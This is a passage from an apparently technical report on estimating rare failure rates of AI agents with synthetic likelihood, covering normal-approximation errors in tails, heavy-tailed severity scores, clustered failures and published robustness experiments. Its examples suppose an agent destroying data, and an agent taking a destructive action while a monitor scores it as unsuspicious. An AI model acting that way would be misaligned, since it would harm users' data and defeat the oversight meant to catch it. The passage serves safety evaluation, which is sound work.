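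The second step has to use the old agent because the logs depend on how that agent behaved as well as how people used it. The third step assumes that people will use the new agent as they used the old one. That may be wrong if the new agent is more capable and people trust it with harder or riskier work.

Some companies already do part of this by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell et al., 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents before release. A simulator called Snowglobe generates customers who react to the agent, and it returns invented results for the agent's tool calls so that none reach the bank's systems. Nubank used 4,000 real conversations to configure its simulators and kept another 4,000 for testing, 1,000 from each of four versions of the agent. It compared each set of 1,000 with 250 simulated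 conversations on measures such as message length, number of turns and the scores of five automated evaluators. The mix of use cases in the configuration could serve as θ, and the comparison measures could serve as summaries. But Nubank chose one configuration and did not calculate a posterior over the alternatives.

A posterior would require many more conversations. A hundred replicates of a 1,000-conversation test set would take 100,000 simulated conversations for a single value of θ. Nubank used a little over 16,000 in total when it screened replacement models. If every summary is a plain average over independent conversations, the developer can estimate the covariance matrix from one pool without forming batches, because the matrix for an average of 1,000 conversations is the matrix for single conversations divided by 1,000. A pool of 10,000 gives the simulated mean the same precision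 as ten full replicates, and estimates the covariance much better than they would.

The summaries also have to respond to θ. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users, such as changing the user's goal, removing the user's constraints or telling the user to approve broken work, and checked whether scores on existing quality measures fell. Each of four earlier sets of measures detected at most six of the ten faults. A developer could similarly change one parameter at a time and check whether any summary changes. If none does, the posterior for that parameter will largely match the prior. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the simulated population can resemble the real one on average while individual simulated users pursue the wrong goals. This matters a great deal if the agent does damage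 mainly when a user states an unusual constraint.

However, more summaries do not always improve the estimate. Grazian and Fan fitted the Ricker map 250 times with five summaries and again with Wood's thirteen, some of which were less obviously normal. With thirteen, the synthetic-likelihood estimates of the growth rate became more uncertain and more biased, while those from simple approximate Bayesian computation improved. Including the number of rare failures as a summary would be a particularly bad idea, because its simulated variance would often be zero.

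The developer can still use that number by including its exact probability in the likelihood. Campbell and colleagues multiply an ordinary likelihood for the individual values they can see by a synthetic likelihood for the published aggregate. Likewise, if the new agent ran N real episodes in a limited release without failing, the developer can multiply the synthetic likelihood by (1 − p(failure | θ))^N, provided that those episodes are independent of the logs used to compute the summaries. The developer then uses the normal approximation only where the likelihood has no formula.

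### How uncertainty about conditions affects the rate

Many developers would be tempted to find the best-fitting θ and report the failure rate there. This can badly understate the risk. Suppose that an agent destroys data only if ten tool calls in an episode all return malformed responses, and that each does so independently with probability q. The failure rate is q^10, which is about one in a million when q = 0.25. If θ is the natural logarithm of q, the rate equals exp(10θ). (If only some of these episodes ended in failure, the rate would be exp(a + 10θ) for some constant a, and the rest of the argument would be the same.)

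Suppose also that the logs give a normal posterior for θ, centred on q = 0.25, with standard deviation σ. The average failure rate over this posterior is the rate at the centre multiplied by exp(10²σ²/2) = exp(50σ²). With σ = 0.3, one standard deviation takes q from 0.25 down to 0.19 or up to 0.34. This seemingly modest uncertainty gives a multiplier of exp(4.5), or about 90 (87 after accounting for the fact that q cannot exceed 1), and an average rate of about one in 12,000. With σ = 0.15, the multiplier is only about 3 and the average rate is about one in 340,000. Reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.15 would take about four times as many real episodes, because the standard deviation of a posterior is usually inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data.

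The average rate gives the expected number of failures, but not the chance of at least one. Every episode shares the same unknown q, so a developer who wants that chance should calculate it at each q and then average the results. In the example with σ = 0.3, a million episodes would produce more than 80 failures on average, but the chance of at least one is about 56%. If the failures were independent, at least one would be practically certain. The average is high because there are thousands of failures in a few of the plausible cases, though many have none.

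Those few worlds also make the average hard to compute. With σ = 0.3, about half of the average comes from values of q above 0.61, which are more than three standard deviations above the centre on the logarithmic scale and have a posterior probability of 0.13%. Even if the random walk yielded 1,000 independent draws from the posterior, there would be a 26% chance that none fell in that region. The synthetic likelihood is also least reliable at such values, because the real summary lies far into the tail of the simulated ones. An error in the tail can therefore affect this calculation even though the developer never calculates a failure rate directly from a normal curve.

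Further data on failures can help a great deal. Suppose a limited release of the agent produces 10,000 real episodes without a failure. Alone, these episodes show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Including them in the posterior with σ = 0.3 lowers the average rate from about 90 times the central rate to about 6 times, because a run without failures is very unlikely at the values of q that contributed most to the average.

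This calculation doesn't make a rare failure easier to simulate. The rate has a formula in the invented example, but for a real agent the developer would have to estimate p(failure | θ) from episodes. Precise estimates at hundreds of values of θ would take far too many episodes. It takes fewer to draw a new θ for every episode, run the agent once and count failures across all the episodes, because each episode then fails with probability equal to the average rate. Estimating that average with a relative error of 10% would still take about 1.2 million episodes if it is one in 12,000, and 34 million if it is one in 340,000.

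There may also be no θ at which the simulator behaves like the real world. In that case, *Robust Simulation Based Inference* (Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman, 2025) treats the target as the θ whose simulated distribution is closest to the real one by a chosen measure. That θ can be the closest match for everyday behaviour and still give the wrong rate for a rare failure.

Even so, this is the formulation that suits synthetic likelihood, because the likelihood has no formula, the data are averages of common events, and there are few enough parameters to search.

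### Published applications

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published work applying synthetic likelihood to an AI agent's failure rate. The closest work on language models uses approximate Bayesian computation, but not to estimate how often a model fails. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the simulator to diagnose patients. The program picks a possible diagnosis, has the model describe a patient who has it, and keeps the diagnosis if that description is similar enough to the real patient's. After many rounds, each diagnosis's share of the accepted descriptions estimates its probability. This improved accuracy by up to 46.9% over the models' own stated or internal probabilities. The paper also describes earlier work by Shen and colleagues, who used the same family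 of methods to tune prompts.

Synthetic likelihood does appear in *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026), where an AI system looks for equations that explain experimental data. A language model proposes equations, and a statistical program scores them. For systems with hidden random states, such as a simulated neuron, the scoring mostly uses a particle filter, which Murphy compares with Bayesian synthetic likelihood. The AI system is only a tool for finding the neuron's unknown properties. *G-Sim* (2025) similarly has a language model design a simulator and then fits its numerical parameters to data. One version estimates a full posterior with a neural network but runs the final simulator with a single value from it, such as the mean. In the example with ten tool errors, using a single value would give a rate near one in a million when the average was one in 12,000.

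Several projects apply a simple correction to language-model simulations of human behaviour, without computing a posterior. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) found that simulated users were more active than real ones, and corrects their activity with a curve fitted to pre-experiment data. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) fits a straight line from simulated to real behaviour. Such corrections may work well for common outcomes. But if the simulation contained no failures, the line's prediction would be its intercept, which depends entirely on how well the simulator reproduced other behaviour.

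*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard* argues that researchers should treat simulations with many language-model agents as draws from a posterior and check them accordingly. In one experiment with 25 simulated agents, raising the temperature (a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words) made the results converge precisely on the wrong distribution. One check the paper proposes is simulation-based calibration, which generates data from known parameters and tests whether the inferred posteriors contain those parameters as often as they should. A developer using synthetic likelihood could run the same check, but it would not show whether the simulator resembled real use.

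Searches for earlier work also find many papers on "agent-based models", in which the agents are usually simple simulated people or firms. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) reports that economists increasingly fit such models with approximate Bayesian computation and related methods. The two meanings of "agent" sometimes overlap. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) uses language models to control the simulated people, and defines calibration as finding parameters that make the simulation's aggregate results match real data. This is close to estimating the conditions of use, but the result of interest is a population's behaviour, for example in an epidemic.

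Inferring a simulator's parameters from real runs is most developed in robotics. *BayesSim* (2019) computes a posterior for these parameters from a robot's recorded movements, so that engineers can train the robot under a range of plausible conditions. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that many parameter settings can produce the same movements, which often gives the posterior several peaks. The same could happen with an agent if, for example, careless users and unreliable tools produced equally long conversations. Modeling the summaries as normally distributed doesn't prevent this, because the posterior for θ need not be normal.

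In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) applied a similar idea to a four-wheeled robot with a broken axle. Their neural network inferred from the robot's movements on snow that friction was low and the front-left wheel was spinning freely. The robot then practised in simulators drawn from the posterior rather than in a single best fit, which would have relied too heavily on scarce data and an imperfect simulator. On rough ground, the robot completed 26% of its laps when trained further only on real data, 52% when the method also inferred the simulator's physical parameters, and 70% when it also modelled the simulator's remaining errors.

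Yu and Liu sometimes pull the sampled conditions towards the centre of the posterior, because a robot learns little from surfaces so slippery or sticky that it can hardly move. That makes sense for training, but someone estimating a rare failure rate should not do the same. In the example with ten tool errors, halving the posterior's spread without collecting more data would reduce the estimated failure rate by a factor of nearly 30.

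## What the theorems say about the centre and the tail

Statisticians have proved that synthetic likelihood finds the right parameters for large data sets, provided that the summary statistics obey a central limit theorem. Averages of common events usually meet this condition, but counts of rare failures meet it only when the data set is so large that the developer could simply count the failures. The proof also covers only the parameters, and older theorems show that the normal approximation can be badly wrong in the tail.

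### The guarantee for the parameters

The main result is due to Frazier, Nott and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian inference using synthetic likelihood*. Let n be the number of episodes in the data set, and let b(θ) be the value on which the summaries settle when the simulator runs at θ for a very long time. The theorem assumes that:

- the gap between the summaries and their long-run value, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution with finite variance, both for the real data and for simulated data at every θ near the correct one (the paper also allows scaling factors other than √n);
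- no two values of θ share the same b(θ), and near the correct θ a small change in any parameter shifts b(θ);
- the covariance matrix, multiplied by n, settles on a limit that is neither zero nor infinite in any direction;
- the prior is continuous and positive around the correct θ.

Under these conditions, the posterior for θ approaches a normal curve as n grows. With one parameter and one summary, its standard deviation is the standard deviation of the summary divided by the slope of b(θ). In the earlier example of malformed tool responses, the slope was about 3.6 and the summary had a standard deviation of 0.11, so the posterior standard deviation would be about 0.03 with 150 real episodes. With 15,000 episodes, it would be about 0.003. If the covariance matrix is right, a 95% interval from this posterior contains the correct θ in about 95% of repeated data sets.

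The theorem only requires the simulator to reproduce the long-run summaries at some θ, so the simulator can be wrong in other details. Frazier and Drovandi (2020) point out in *Robust Approximate Bayesian Inference with Synthetic Likelihood* that if no such θ exists, the observed summaries lie in the tail of the fitted normal curve at every θ.

The theorem also requires the number of replicates, N_r, to grow with the number of episodes, n. If the tails of the prior shrink only as a power of the distance from its centre, N_r has to grow faster than √n, so going from 10,000 episodes to a million would take more than ten times as many replicates. If the tails shrink as fast as a normal curve's, N_r can grow at any rate, however slow. The gap between the posterior computed from replicates and the one computed with the exact mean and covariance shrinks in proportion to 1/N_r, which helps to explain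 why Price and colleagues found that N_r made so little difference. But the constants in these rates are unknown, so nobody can use the rates to decide whether 100 replicates are enough for a particular simulator.

The 1/N_r result also assumes that the summaries are sub-Gaussian, which means that their extreme values are no more common than under some normal curve. Because the theorem assumes light tails, it cannot be evidence for them.

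Even the conclusion about θ is weak in the tail of the posterior, because it concerns the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. In the example with ten malformed tool responses, half of the average failure rate came from values of q with a posterior probability of 0.13%. A total variation distance of 0.1% would normally count as excellent agreement but would allow that probability to be anything from 0.03% to 0.23%.

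Some newer methods replace the normal curve with a neural network trained on simulations. Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, proved that these methods have guarantees similar to those of synthetic likelihood, often with much less computation. In one example, they estimate how many particles contaminate a block of steel, where the particles' sizes follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. With 1,000 observations and 1,000 training simulations, the network's 80% intervals contained the true rate 97% of the time, so they were much too wide. With a million simulations, they contained it 80% of the time, as they should. The network also has difficulty with tails, however, because it has to extrapolate when the observed summary is far from most of the simulated ones.

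### Why counts of rare failures stay skewed

For any fixed failure rate p, even one in a million, the number of failures in n episodes becomes approximately normal as n grows. But n has to be much larger than 1/p, and real tests of rare failures are far smaller than that. A more realistic limit lets n grow while p shrinks, with the expected number of failures, λ = np, held fixed. The count then approaches a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. For 1,000 episodes and p = 10^-4, the differences between the exact probabilities and the Poisson ones add up to less than 2np², or 0.00002. In this limit the count stays approximately Poisson as n grows, so the first condition of the theorem fails.

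We can see how far a Poisson count is from normal by looking at its cumulants, a series of numbers that starts with the mean and variance and continues with measures of asymmetry and tail weight. *The Method of Cumulants for the Normal Approximation* (Döring, Jansen and Schubert, 2021) explains that every cumulant after the variance is zero for a normal distribution, whereas every cumulant of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, λ. Skewness is the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, so for a Poisson count it is λ/λ^(3/2) = 1/√λ. It is 3.2 when λ, the expected number of failures, is 0.1, and 0.32 when λ is 10.

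A developer needs about a hundred expected failures to bring the skewness of the count down to 0.1. That is already enough to measure the failure rate to within about 10% by counting, so the normal curve describes the count well only when it adds little to the estimate.

### Absolute error and the Berry–Esseen bound

The central limit theorem by itself does not say how close the normal curve is for a given n. The Berry–Esseen inequality does. Take n independent values from one distribution, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and let β be the average of their absolute values cubed. Then for every x, the probability that their sum divided by √n is at most x differs from the normal probability by no more than

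C β / √n.

He and Cheng (2026), in *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True*, use the fact that C = 0.4690 works for every n. They prove that C = 0.4097, the smallest possible value, works once n is large enough. Their proof covers n above a threshold with more than 40 quadrillion digits, which they did not try to reduce. For data with only two possible values, such as failure and no failure, Schulz had already proved that C = 0.4097 works for every n.

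For failures, β is about 1/√p when p is small, so the bound is about 0.41/√(np). With 1,000 episodes and p = 10^-4, the bound is 1.3, which gives no information because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. With 100 expected failures (np = 100), the bound is 0.04.

The bound is tighter for averages of severity scores, but still too loose for rare events. With β = 2 and 10,000 episodes in a batch, it is 0.0094. If the normal curve gives a probability of one in a million that the batch average exceeds some level, the inequality implies only that the true probability is below about 1 in 106. Since β is at least 1, a bound of one in a million requires a batch of at least about 220 billion values. A better constant would hardly help, because lowering it from 0.4690 to 0.4097 reduces the bound by only 13%.

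The inequality limits the difference between two probabilities, but for a rare event the useful quantity is their ratio. An error of 0.001 is negligible when the true probability is 30%, but it could make the estimate a thousand times too high when the true probability is 10^-6.

### Cramér's correction for the ratio

The Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér worked on insurance, where it was not enough to know that total claims were approximately normal. He wanted to know how large the error was for unusually large totals. Cramér (2018), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, the English translation of an article from 1938, gives the answer as a ratio. If x is the distance above the mean in standard deviations of the sum, and γ is the skewness of a single value, then

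(true tail probability) / (normal tail probability) ≈ exp(γx³ / (6√n)).

This is only the first term in the exponent, which is a series that also depends on the higher cumulants. The theorem requires the average of e^(hX), where X is a single value, to be finite for all h near zero, which rules out heavy tails.

Cramér's proof reweights the distribution so that the extreme sum becomes the expected sum. It multiplies the probability of each value y by e^(hy), with h chosen to produce this shift, and rescales the results to add up to one. The normal approximation is then accurate at the extreme sum, because that value is now at the centre of the sum's distribution. Reversing the reweighting gives the original tail probability. Importance sampling simulations often use the same reweighting.

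The ratio of the true tail probability to the normal one, at x standard deviations for an average of n values, approaches 1 only if x is much smaller than n^(1/6), which is 3.2 for a thousand values and 10 for a million. Doubling x at the same relative error requires 64 times as many values, because the exponent contains x³/√n. For averages of 10,000 scores with a skewness of 2, the true probability at 4.75 standard deviations is about 1.4 times the normal one. For averages of a million such scores, it is about 4% higher than the normal one.

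Failure counts need far more episodes. The skewness of a single yes-or-no result is about 1/√p, so the exponent is x³/(6√(np)), which depends on the number of episodes only through the expected number of failures, np. For the normal curve to be within 10% at 4.75 standard deviations, np has to be about 35,000, which means 350 million episodes at p = 10^-4.

With fewer expected failures, the error is much larger. In a batch with 10 expected failures, the Poisson probability of 23 or more is 3.0 × 10^-4. A normal curve with the same mean and variance gives 3.9 × 10^-5, taking the area above 22.5 as is usual for whole numbers, so the true probability is 7.7 times as high. Cramér's first term gives a ratio of 26, and adding the second term lowers it to 3.4. The full exponent, which has a simple formula for a Poisson count, gives 7.9. The first term shows the direction of the error but is too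 inaccurate to correct a normal estimate this far into the tail.

Suppose instead that the expected number of failures is 0.1. The Poisson probability of three or more failures is then 1.5 × 10^-4, while the normal curve gives 1.6 × 10^-14, which is too low by a factor of about ten billion.

In the lower tail, the normal curve overestimates the probability instead. With 10 expected failures, the true probability of none is 4.5 × 10^-5. The normal curve gives values below 0.5 a probability of 1.3 × 10^-3, which is 29 times too high. Negative skewness would reverse the errors in both tails.

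### Heavy tails and single large values

Some severity scores a developer might use, such as the amount of data deleted or money lost, could well have heavy tails. The simplest heavy tail is a power law, in which the probability of exceeding x falls roughly as x^(−α). The variance is finite if α is above 2 and infinite if it is below 2.

When α is above 2, the central limit theorem still holds for averages, but the normal curve fails much closer to the centre than in Cramér's case. Mikosch and Yslas (2019), in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*, present a theorem by the Russian mathematician S. V. Nagaev. For values with mean 0 and variance 1, and with very slightly more than a finite variance, the probability that the sum of n of them exceeds x is approximately

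(the normal tail probability at x/√n) + n × P(X > x).

The second term is roughly the probability that one of the n values exceeds x by itself. It dominates beyond about √((α − 2) ln n) standard deviations. With α = 3, that point is 2.6 standard deviations for a thousand values and 3.7 for a million, so it moves outwards very slowly as n grows.

For scores that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom (α = 3), Nagaev's formula gives a chance of about 6 in 100,000 that the average of 1,000 scores is more than 4.75 standard errors too high. That is roughly sixty times the normal figure, and with a million scores the chance is still three times the normal figure. A batch of 1,000 reaches that level mainly because one episode scored about 150 standard deviations above the mean while the rest were ordinary. With light-tailed scores, a very high average comes from many values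 being a little higher than usual.

Tail estimates are even less accurate, because they depend on single scores, and no averaging brings the distribution of those scores closer to normal. The table below compares the upper tail of the same t distribution with that of a normal curve of equal variance.

| True tail probability | Standard deviations above the mean | Probability under the normal curve | Error of the normal curve |
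|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.36 | 8.7% | 1.7 times too high |
| 1% | 2.62 | 0.44% | 2.3 times too low |
| 0.1% | 5.90 | 1.8 × 10^-9 | 540,000 times too low |
| 0.01% | 12.8 | 6 × 10^-38 | about 10^33 times too low |

The normal curve overestimates the tail probability out to about 2.1 standard deviations, where both distributions give 1.8%, and underestimates it beyond that. The t distribution has the same variance, but much of it comes from a few extreme values, so fewer values lie at moderate distances. A developer who checked the fitted curve against the worst 5% of scores would therefore conclude that it was cautious. If the same developer set the failure threshold at 4.75 standard deviations, the curve would give a failure rate of one in a million, while the true rate would be about 1 in 530.

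With a tail this heavy, even a small test might give some warning. Among 300 scores, about four would lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.8 for a normal distribution. But a heavy tail can also be nearly undetectable in ordinary data. Döring and colleagues consider a normal variable plus a small multiple of a heavy-tailed one. To put numbers on their example, let each score be a standard normal value plus 0.05 × Y, where Y exceeds any y with probability exp(−√y). The heavy part contributes only about 5% of the variance. It gives the scores a skewness of 0.07, which is too small to detect in a sample of 300, because the skewness of 300 truly normal scores typically differs from zero by 0.14.

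A normal curve with the correct mean and variance puts the chance of a score above 5 at about 9 × 10^-7. The true chance is at least 2.3 × 10^-5, or about 26 times higher. A score can reach 5 because the normal part is very large or because Y is above 100. The second is much more likely, and for higher scores the normal part becomes irrelevant.

If α is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the covariance matrix has no finite value to estimate. Averages do not approach a normal distribution under any scaling, and only the large-value approximation still holds. With α = 1.5, the largest of n values grows roughly as n^(2/3), faster than √n, the rate at which the spread of a sum grows when the variance is finite. The sample variance tends to keep rising as data accumulate. A developer can avoid this by summarising with the median instead of the mean, since medians usually obey a central limit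 theorem even when the variance is infinite. The median may work well for estimating the simulator's parameters, but it contains almost no information about rare, very bad episodes.

Capping the scores is another option, and some scores have a natural cap, such as the size of the disk. *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables* (Chong and Borovkov, 2025) studies this for an insurer that passes on all losses above a set amount. If the cap stays fixed while the batch grows, Cramér's theory applies again. If the cap is high enough that few batches reach it, capping hardly changes the probability of totals noticeably below the cap but makes higher totals much less likely.

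Suppose α = 3, the cap is M above the mean, and the expected number of values above the cap is 0.01 per batch. Without the cap, the batch total exceeds its expected value by 2M about once in 800 batches, usually because of one very large value. With the cap, two values have to reach it while the rest add up to at least their expected total, which happens about once in 40,000 batches. However, if the failure threshold is below the cap, capping does not change the failure rate.

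### Failures that come in clusters

All of these results assume independent values, but episodes in a simulated deployment often share a context, such as one customer's set of tools or one code repository. The agent may be unsafe in only a few contexts. Suppose that in 1% of contexts the agent fails in 1% of episodes, and it never fails in the others. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000.

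A developer samples 100 contexts and runs 100 episodes in each. The probability that a context produces no failures is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.99^100, or 0.9937, so the probability of no failures in all 10,000 episodes is 0.9937^100, or 53%. If every episode failed independently at the same overall rate, it would be 37%. The expected number of failures is 1 in both cases, but clustering raises the variance of the count from 1.00 to 1.98 and its skewness from 1.0 to about 1.75. Five or more failures occur in 3.0% of clustered tests and 0.37% of independent ones. A normal curve with the clustered variance of 1.98 would give 0.6%.

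Clustering has this effect even though the results of two episodes in the same context have a correlation of only about 0.01. With m episodes per context and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the episodes were independent, so even a small correlation greatly increases the variance when m is large. If a synthetic-likelihood simulation reproduces the contexts, its replicates will have the right variance. Dividing the covariance of single conversations by the batch size instead would miss all the extra variance.

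A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it seems when episodes share contexts. If episodes were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence after 10,000 episodes without a failure. If the developer knows that episodes in unsafe contexts fail 1% of the time, but not how common those contexts are, the bound rises to 4.7 in 10,000. If every episode in an unsafe context fails, the test amounts to only 100 independent trials, one per context, and the bound is about 3%. Drawing a new context for each episode, where practical, makes the failures independent, so the usual formulas apply.

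Frazier, Nott and colleagues give an example with a similar excess of variance. They generate 20 counts with mean 5 and variance 10, but fit a Poisson model, in which the variance equals the mean. Under this model the average of the counts has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the true value is 0.71, so the posterior is too narrow. They widen it by resampling the observed counts to estimate how much the average varies. This works because the average of 20 counts of a common event is close to normal. It would not help after a test with no failures, because every resample would also contain no failures.

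### Several extremes at once

Many serious failures require more than one thing to go wrong, such as an agent taking a destructive action while a monitor gives it an unusually low suspicion score. Synthetic likelihood fits a joint normal distribution to its summaries, and this distribution underestimates how often extremes occur together when they have a common cause.

The reason is the shape of the joint normal distribution. If two jointly normal statistics have a correlation of 0.5 and one is in its top 1%, the other is in its own top 1% with probability 13%. This probability falls to 5.4% for the top 0.1% and to about 0.45% for the top one in a million. At any correlation below 1, it approaches zero as the threshold becomes more extreme. If a single fault can push both statistics to extreme values, the probability does not have to fall.

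Suppose two scores are independent standard normal values in ordinary episodes, but in one episode in 10,000 a shared fault raises both by six. The fault gives them a correlation of only 0.004. A joint normal distribution with the correct means, variances and correlation gives a chance of about one in a billion that both exceed 4. The true chance is nearly one in 10,000, because both scores exceed 4 in almost every episode with the fault. The normal distribution underestimates this chance by a factor of more than 80,000, compared with a factor of about four for the chance that a single score exceeds 4.

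The Berry–Esseen inequality has versions for several statistics at once. *Sharp and explicit Berry–Esseen inequalities over convex sets* (2026) bounds the difference between the true and normal probabilities of any convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The region where both scores exceed 4 is convex, so the bound covers it. But this bound too limits absolute error, and probabilities of one in a billion and one in 10,000 could easily both be smaller than that limit.

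## Experiments on synthetic likelihood with non-normal summaries

The theorems apply to very large data sets, so they are little help to a developer who has a few thousand episodes and some badly skewed summaries. Statisticians have studied such cases by running synthetic likelihood on problems where they know the right posterior or can approximate it with a slower method. Synthetic likelihood often works when the summaries are clearly not normal, but it can fail badly when a few simulated summaries are enormous. All these experiments measure how well the method recovers the simulator's parameters.

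### Five tests with non-normal summaries

An, Nott and Drovandi (2019) ran the most thorough tests, in *Robust Bayesian Synthetic Likelihood via a Semi-Parametric Approach*. They tried the standard method and two versions that relax the normal assumption on each of five problems. For the time series and queue problems, they could sample the true posterior with a long MCMC run. For the steel particle and boom-and-bust population problems, they used approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) as the reference, which is feasible when there are few summaries. For the toad problem, their only reference was the parameter values that had generated the data.

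| Problem | Summaries | Departure from normal | Result of the standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | All 50 data values | Set by the experimenters | Accurate for normal values, poor for the rest |
| Queue | Logarithms of 50 gaps between departures | Like no common distribution | Very poor |
| Steel particles | Number of particles and three measures of size | Long right tails in three of the four | Long spells at bad settings |
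| Toad movements | 44 scores from a fitted curve | Slight | Close to the other methods |
| Boom-and-bust population | 12 averages and measures of shape | Large in all 12 | Further from ABC than the semi-parametric version |

In the time series, each value is a random shock plus fractions of the two shocks before it, so the 50 values are jointly normal. An and colleagues then distorted the values with a formula. One setting of the formula turns each value x into 2x√(1 + x²), which roughly doubles small values but turns 3 into about 19. Afterward, about 0.15% of values lie more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with one in a million under a normal distribution.

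The experiments measured accuracy by the total variation distance from the true posterior, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Over 30 data sets, the standard method's average distance was 0.07 with undistorted values, 0.42 with stretched tails, 0.41 with skewed values, and 0.47 when each value had its own random distortion. The semi-parametric version's distances in the three distorted cases were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.16. Anyone who knows the formula can undo the distortion, so it destroys no information, and the extra error comes from using the wrong density.

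An even harder example was a queue in which customers arrive at random and a single server takes between θ₁ and θ₂ minutes over each, with every duration in that range equally likely. Even with 1,000 replicates per step, the standard method's average distance from the true posterior was between 0.72 and 0.89, depending on the pair of parameters compared. The problem here is a sharp cutoff rather than extreme values. No gap between departures can be shorter than θ₁, so one short gap rules out every value of θ₁ above it, and a normal curve has no such cutoff.

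### A single extreme replicate

The steel problem does involve extremes. Engineers believe that metal fatigue starts at the largest impurity in a block, but they can see only the impurities' cross-sections on a cut surface. The model gives the impurity sizes a generalised Pareto distribution, which is a standard model for values above a threshold and can have a heavy tail. The summaries are the number of particles and the logarithms of three measures of their size, including the smallest and the largest. All three logarithms still had long right tails.

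With 50 replicates per step, the standard method accepted parameter values that ABC and the semi-parametric version rejected. To find out why, An and colleagues estimated the likelihood 300 times at a good setting and 300 times at a poor one. Some of the standard method's estimates at the poor setting were about as high as those at the good setting, so a random walk could get stuck at the poor one.

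An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that 50 replicates of one summary have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the real summary is 8. The normal density there is about 5 × 10^-15, so this setting correctly looks like a very poor fit. If one replicate is changed to 50, the fitted mean rises to 1 and the fitted standard deviation to about 7. The density at 8 is then 0.035, roughly seven trillion times higher.

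A developer who summarised each batch of agent episodes by its largest severity score could easily run into the same problem. Heavy tails are therefore dangerous even for someone who only wants to estimate the parameters, if extreme values affect the summaries.

### Heavy-tailed inputs with well-behaved summaries

In the toad problem, the extreme values hardly affect the summaries. The model follows 66 toads for 63 days. Each night a toad moves a random distance, drawn from a stable distribution with infinite variance, and then either stays there or returns to an earlier refuge. An and colleagues took logarithms of the distances moved over one, two, four and eight days and fitted a mixture of four normal curves to each set. Their 44 summaries measure how strongly a new data set would pull the parameters of those curves away from their fitted values.

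These summaries were close to normal despite the infinite variance of the nightly moves, and the three methods gave similar posteriors. An and colleagues then distorted the summaries by raising their absolute values to the power 1.5 or 2 while keeping their signs. The standard method's posterior shifted more as the power increased, while the other two methods were less affected.

The toad model is the most encouraging of the five problems for estimating rare failures, because the simulator keeps its heavy tail and the normal curve has to describe only the summaries. The exponent α controls how fast the tail shrinks. At its true value of 1.7, the chance that a single nightly move exceeds 100 times the distribution's scale is about one in 10,000. That chance roughly doubles if α is 1.6 and halves if α is 1.8, so even a moderately accurate estimate of α would give a useful tail probability.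 But this works only because the simulator's tail already has the right form.

The boom-and-bust population grows until it passes a limit, crashes, and recovers with the help of occasional arrivals. Its 12 summaries are the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of tail weight) of the population, of its changes, and of the ratios between successive sizes. The semi-parametric version came closer to ABC than the standard method did, but still differed visibly from it. Many of the summaries have curved relationships, which correlations cannot describe.

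### Other evidence on robustness

Earlier studies were more favourable to the standard method. An and colleagues report that Price and colleagues found it fairly robust to non-normal summaries, and themselves call it "remarkably robust on occasions". In *Bootstrapped synthetic likelihood*, Everitt (2017) tested it on a model of predators and prey, with nine summaries that included average population sizes and correlations between successive counts. Everitt saw no clear sign that the normal assumption did any harm, even though the summaries were far from normal and some simulated populations died out or grew without limit.

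This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because the comparison was with ABC at a fairly loose tolerance and the random walks moved slowly. A walk of 50,000 steps was equivalent to about 150 independent draws from the posterior with 50 replicates per step, and to about 12 with ten replicates. With five replicates, the walk seemed efficient but had explored only a region in the posterior's tail. Even 150 draws are too few to compare the tails of two posteriors, though they are enough to compare the centres.

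Synthetic likelihood did badly in a later experiment on the same kind of model. *Ensemble Kalman inversion approximate Bayesian computation* (Everitt, 2024) used the raw counts of predators and prey at 16 times, with a little added noise, instead of nine summaries. A million steps with 100 replicates each yielded the equivalent of fewer than 50 independent draws. A filter that tracked the populations through time yielded about 50,000 from a run of the same length. Everitt attributes the poor likelihood estimates to the counts being far from normal. But ABC did just as badly, so the large number of statistics probably contributed.

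Standard synthetic likelihood also did worse than ABC on some very simple problems. Fasiolo, Pya and Wood (2016), in *A Comparison of Inferential Methods for Highly Nonlinear State Space Models*, simulated 50 records from each of five chaotic population models and gave every method the same number of simulations. ABC had smaller errors on all five models. Their possible explanations are the normal approximation, the bias from using a finite number of replicates, and the details of their set-up.

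These results suggest that the choice of summaries matters more than whether each one passes a normality test. The method did well with 44 carefully constructed scores from a heavy-tailed model but very badly with 32 raw counts from an ordinary model.

### Replacing the normal curve with a smoothed histogram

The semi-parametric version lets each summary have its own shape and uses a normal model only for the relations between summaries. At each parameter setting, with n replicates, it works as follows:

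1. For each summary, centre a narrow normal curve on every simulated value and average the n curves. The result, called a kernel density estimate, resembles a smoothed histogram.
2. Rank the simulated values of each summary, and replace the value of rank r by Φ⁻¹(r/(n + 1)), roughly what a normal sample would have at that rank. (Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching standard normal value.)
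3. Compute the matrix R of correlations between these replaced values.
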